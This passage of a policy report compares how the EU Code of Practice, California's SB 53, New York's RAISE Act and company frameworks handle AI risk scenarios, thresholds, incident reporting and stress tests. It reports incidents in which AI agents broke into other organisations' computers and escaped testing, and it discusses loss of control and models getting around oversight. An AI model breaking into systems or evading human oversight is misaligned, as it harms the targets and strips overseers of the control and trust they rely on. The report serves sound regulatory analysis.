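In the test, 9 of the 20 people with the agent cause an outage, compared with 1 of the 20 without it. The agent is well over the threshold, so the safeguard becomes required.

The company then has to test the safeguard. It assumed in its estimates that customer approval would cut the rate of this disaster to a fifth, so approval should reduce the testers' success rate from 45% to 9% or less. If 20 new testers all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%. It needs 32 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 9%.

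Suppose all 32 fail, but 30 of the 460 customers have not set up their approval accounts by the planned release date. The company releases the new model to the other 430, and the 30 install updates by hand until their accounts are ready. Known flaws will stay unfixed longer at those 30 sites, so the company should help them finish the setup quickly.

Some scenarios have no useful capability threshold. The pump scenario requires only a short trial and wide access, and a more capable model might make it less likely. In such cases, the company can choose a warning sign and the level at which it will act. For example, it might pause all rollouts if the checker rejects more than 2% of the updates that passed the agent's trial.

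### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice sets out a similar route for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

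That chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

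Developers must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They compile a list from sources such as past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. They then examine what causes each risk and how it behaves, for example whether it could spread quickly or set off other risks.

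The Code's examples include major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure, which seem to cover the pump scenario. However, the Code also requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could leave the scenario out by arguing that a hasty trial and wide access would be just as dangerous with an older model.

In a single sentence, the Code requires developers to write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they identify. It leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer. Other provisions require developers to base their risk modelling on these scenarios, and require testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the hostile people the scenarios describe.

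One provision may discourage developers from looking for new scenarios. A developer can skip independent outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. This exemption applies only if, among other conditions, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. A developer that searches harder for scenarios is therefore more likely to lose the exemption.

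### Acceptance, reports and forecasts

Next, the developer decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

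The developer chooses the tiers but must justify them. It can express its estimate of a risk as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". The Code requires a decision rule but doesn't set a maximum risk, so two developers could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

Before release, the developer normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

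The developer must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs. A serious incident, a near miss or a material change in how people use the model can also require an update. Developers generally need to update reports on their most capable models every six months. The public may see much less, because developers only have to publish summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

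Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their reasons and assumptions. The forecast is most useful when compared with the time needed to build a safeguard. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in six to twelve months, and stronger protection against theft of the weights will take nine, it has to start work now or accept that it may have to hold the model back. Comparing old forecasts with what happened would show whether a developer tends to underestimate how fast it will progress.

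After a serious incident, developers have two to 15 days to send an initial report, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, so assessors can compare it with their scenarios and see which step they missed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines. The office has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, while the chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100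 in the AI safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

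The incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers then became the first serious test of the new powers. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

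The Commission received replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials plan to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

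Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the incidents began during testing and that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

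If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, a developer could break the law by failing to foresee a scenario. That would give developers a strong reason to look for missing scenarios, but it could also encourage them to write hundreds of vague ones so that they can later claim to have foreseen anything. The Commission could discourage this by asking what the developer did about the scenario as well as whether it was on the list.

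### What California and New York require

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

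With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

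None of these duties mentions scenarios. A developer could comply by measuring a list of capabilities and describing what it will do at each score, without tracing how any of those capabilities leads to harm. A developer that writes scenarios can include them in its framework, and the ban on misleading statements gives it some reason to make them accurate.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each item, while California's law requires them to describe how they approach it. The larger difference is that New York has created an office that can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to require scenarios without a new law. A separate bill would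 have the office set minimum standards for frameworks, but it was still in committee when Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) last recorded its status.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Required for each identified risk | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer, with reasons given to the AI Office | The developer | The developer, though the state can make rules |
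| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York originally planned to set its fines ten times as high. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be about $600 million in the EU and less than half an hour's revenue in California.

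The laws also differ in which near misses they reveal. In California, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July probably did not qualify on that ground. The EU Code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Assessors learn more from the EU's approach, because most of the useful evidence about catastrophic scenarios comes from events that stopped early.

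### How companies word their thresholds

Companies' own policies determine which scenarios can delay a release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 first listed the catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and then described scenarios that could lead to them. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. If the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it. Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it used for its Muse Spark model in 2026.

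The 2025 design made scenarios part of the decision itself, but the condition set by the word "uniquely" is hard to meet. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet it. The framework also left out accidents like the pump scenario.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses five criteria to decide whether to track a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that people could not already cause the harm in the same way without advanced AI.

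These criteria concentrate effort on a few extreme dangers, but they exclude most of the update agent's list. The pump scenario is too small. The loss of hospital technicians happens slowly, and hospitals could eventually train new ones. The cold evening scenario is hard to measure because no test of a single model would reveal it. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its framework is for models and that others should assess hospitals and power grids, but this works only if others do assess them.

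Rewording a threshold can change a company's decision about the same agent and the same criminals, because it can change the group the agent is compared with. Anthropic, for example, replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the stolen login test, 9 of 20 testers caused an outage with the agent, and only 1 did without it, so the agent significantly helped. Suppose a third group of 20 had a power engineer to advise them instead, and 16 succeeded. On that comparison, the agent is not yet a substitute for the engineer, and the company could release it without customer approval.

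Under the new wording, a model could still trigger the threshold by providing expertise that a group lacks, but it might not if the group already has an expert and needs only to work faster or make fewer mistakes, however much the model helps. As the stage analysis showed, a group of this second kind may be the most likely to succeed.

A company can have good reasons to reword a threshold, since one that every useful model crosses would be little help in deciding which models to hold back. But Anthropic's old wording might have required action that the new wording does not. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. The most useful justification would list every scenario that triggered a safeguard under the old wording but not under the new one, and explain why each is now acceptable.

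### Who can act on each kind of pathway

The people who can act on direct pathways are usually easy to find. The model's developer can train it to respect restrictions, the seller can narrow its access rights, and a hospital can set its own computers to enforce a freeze on updates. Facilitated pathways involve more organisations, such as the police and the suppliers of dangerous materials, but a company still controls who can use its product and what they can do with it.

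Often no single organization is responsible for a systemic pathway. In the cold-evening scenario, each vendor can see only its own restarts. The grid operator can see the shortage coming but may have no power to change a software vendor's schedule. The AI Office supervises model developers, but the vendors may use models from several of them. The EU Code lists interactions between AI systems as a source of risk, but a developer can't schedule restarts for companies that use its model.

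The vendors also have little reason to act alone. Suppose the blackout has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and would cost $5 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year. Coordinating restarts would save the region nearly all of that loss and cost each of five vendors $200,000 a year, or $1 million in total. But a vendor that held back its restarts alone would pay $200,000 and prevent nothing, because the other four would still cause the shortage. It might also lose customers to a faster rival.

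Someone therefore needs both the information and the authority to coordinate. For the power grid, the simplest solution would be for a regulator to require vendors to book restarts with the grid operator. It is much harder to assign responsibility for a slow loss of skills across hospitals, or for the wider decline in people's influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no existing body controls more than a small part of either.

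### Loss estimates and stress tests

Insurance could give someone a financial reason to look for these connections. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer cover again, with the federal government sharing very large losses. The Treasury now collects data from insurers on the terrorism risks they cover. The insurance market Lloyd's of London also has its members estimate their losses from a fixed set of imagined disasters.

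Regulators could require similar estimates for AI. An insurer that covers hundreds of hospitals would have to find out how many of them depend on the same agent, which would reveal a shared weakness that no single hospital could see. The insurer could charge less to hospitals that kept spare pumps or used a staged rollout.

The regulator would have to choose which insurers to ask. If it asked only the vendors' insurers about the cold evening, each might estimate a loss of zero, because its client's restarts on their own would not have caused a blackout and a court might not hold the client liable. The insurers of the homes and businesses that lost power would give a more realistic figure. Insurers would also face the same lack of data as any other assessor, and a generous government guarantee could leave them with little reason to ask difficult questions.

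Stress tests are a more direct approach. Since 2009, the US Federal Reserve has tested how large banks would cope with the same imagined recession, which can reveal a danger to the whole system that no bank would find by choosing its own scenario. An energy regulator could similarly ask every vendor how many restarts it would schedule on a particular cold evening. Suppose the grid has 7% of its capacity to spare, and each of five vendors would take 2% out of service. Each vendor would pass a test of its own plans, but together they would remove 10%. Even if one cancelled, the other four would remove 8%, which is still more than the grid can spare.

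Such a test costs little, but it reveals only the weaknesses the regulator thinks to look for. Vendors may also prepare for the published scenario and neglect others, so the regulator should change it each time. Testing seems the better place to start for systemic pathways, because it doesn't require anyone to put a reliable price on a catastrophe. The regulator would still need the power to make vendors change their schedules if they fail the test.

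### Does any of this change a release?

A common objection is that scenario lists become paperwork. A company can write the scenarios a regulator expects, describe safeguards it already has, and release the product as planned. Current rules allow this because developers define their own thresholds and judge their own results. An open letter that Uuk summarises makes a similar complaint about the EU's rules, whose most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

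Some evidence suggests that assessments affect releases. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including limits on what it would answer. In 2026 it gave only a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

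These examples don't show that scenarios made the difference, because capability tests could have led to both decisions without anyone writing out a chain of events. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't know what would have happened without an assessment.

Other cases support the objection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the platforms where the company's biological filters were off, and the company released its September models without changing its August assessments of individual pathways. Outside reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind's safety case had any influence on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

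A company could easily collect better evidence by recording its planned release date, access rights and safeguards before each assessment. Afterwards, it could record what it changed and which scenario prompted the change. For the update agent, it would record "separate approval accounts added; 30 customers delayed" under the stolen login scenario. If every entry was "no change" after several releases, either the product was remarkably safe or nobody was using the assessment. An outside reviewer could find out which by choosing a few serious scenarios and asking to see the safeguards work.
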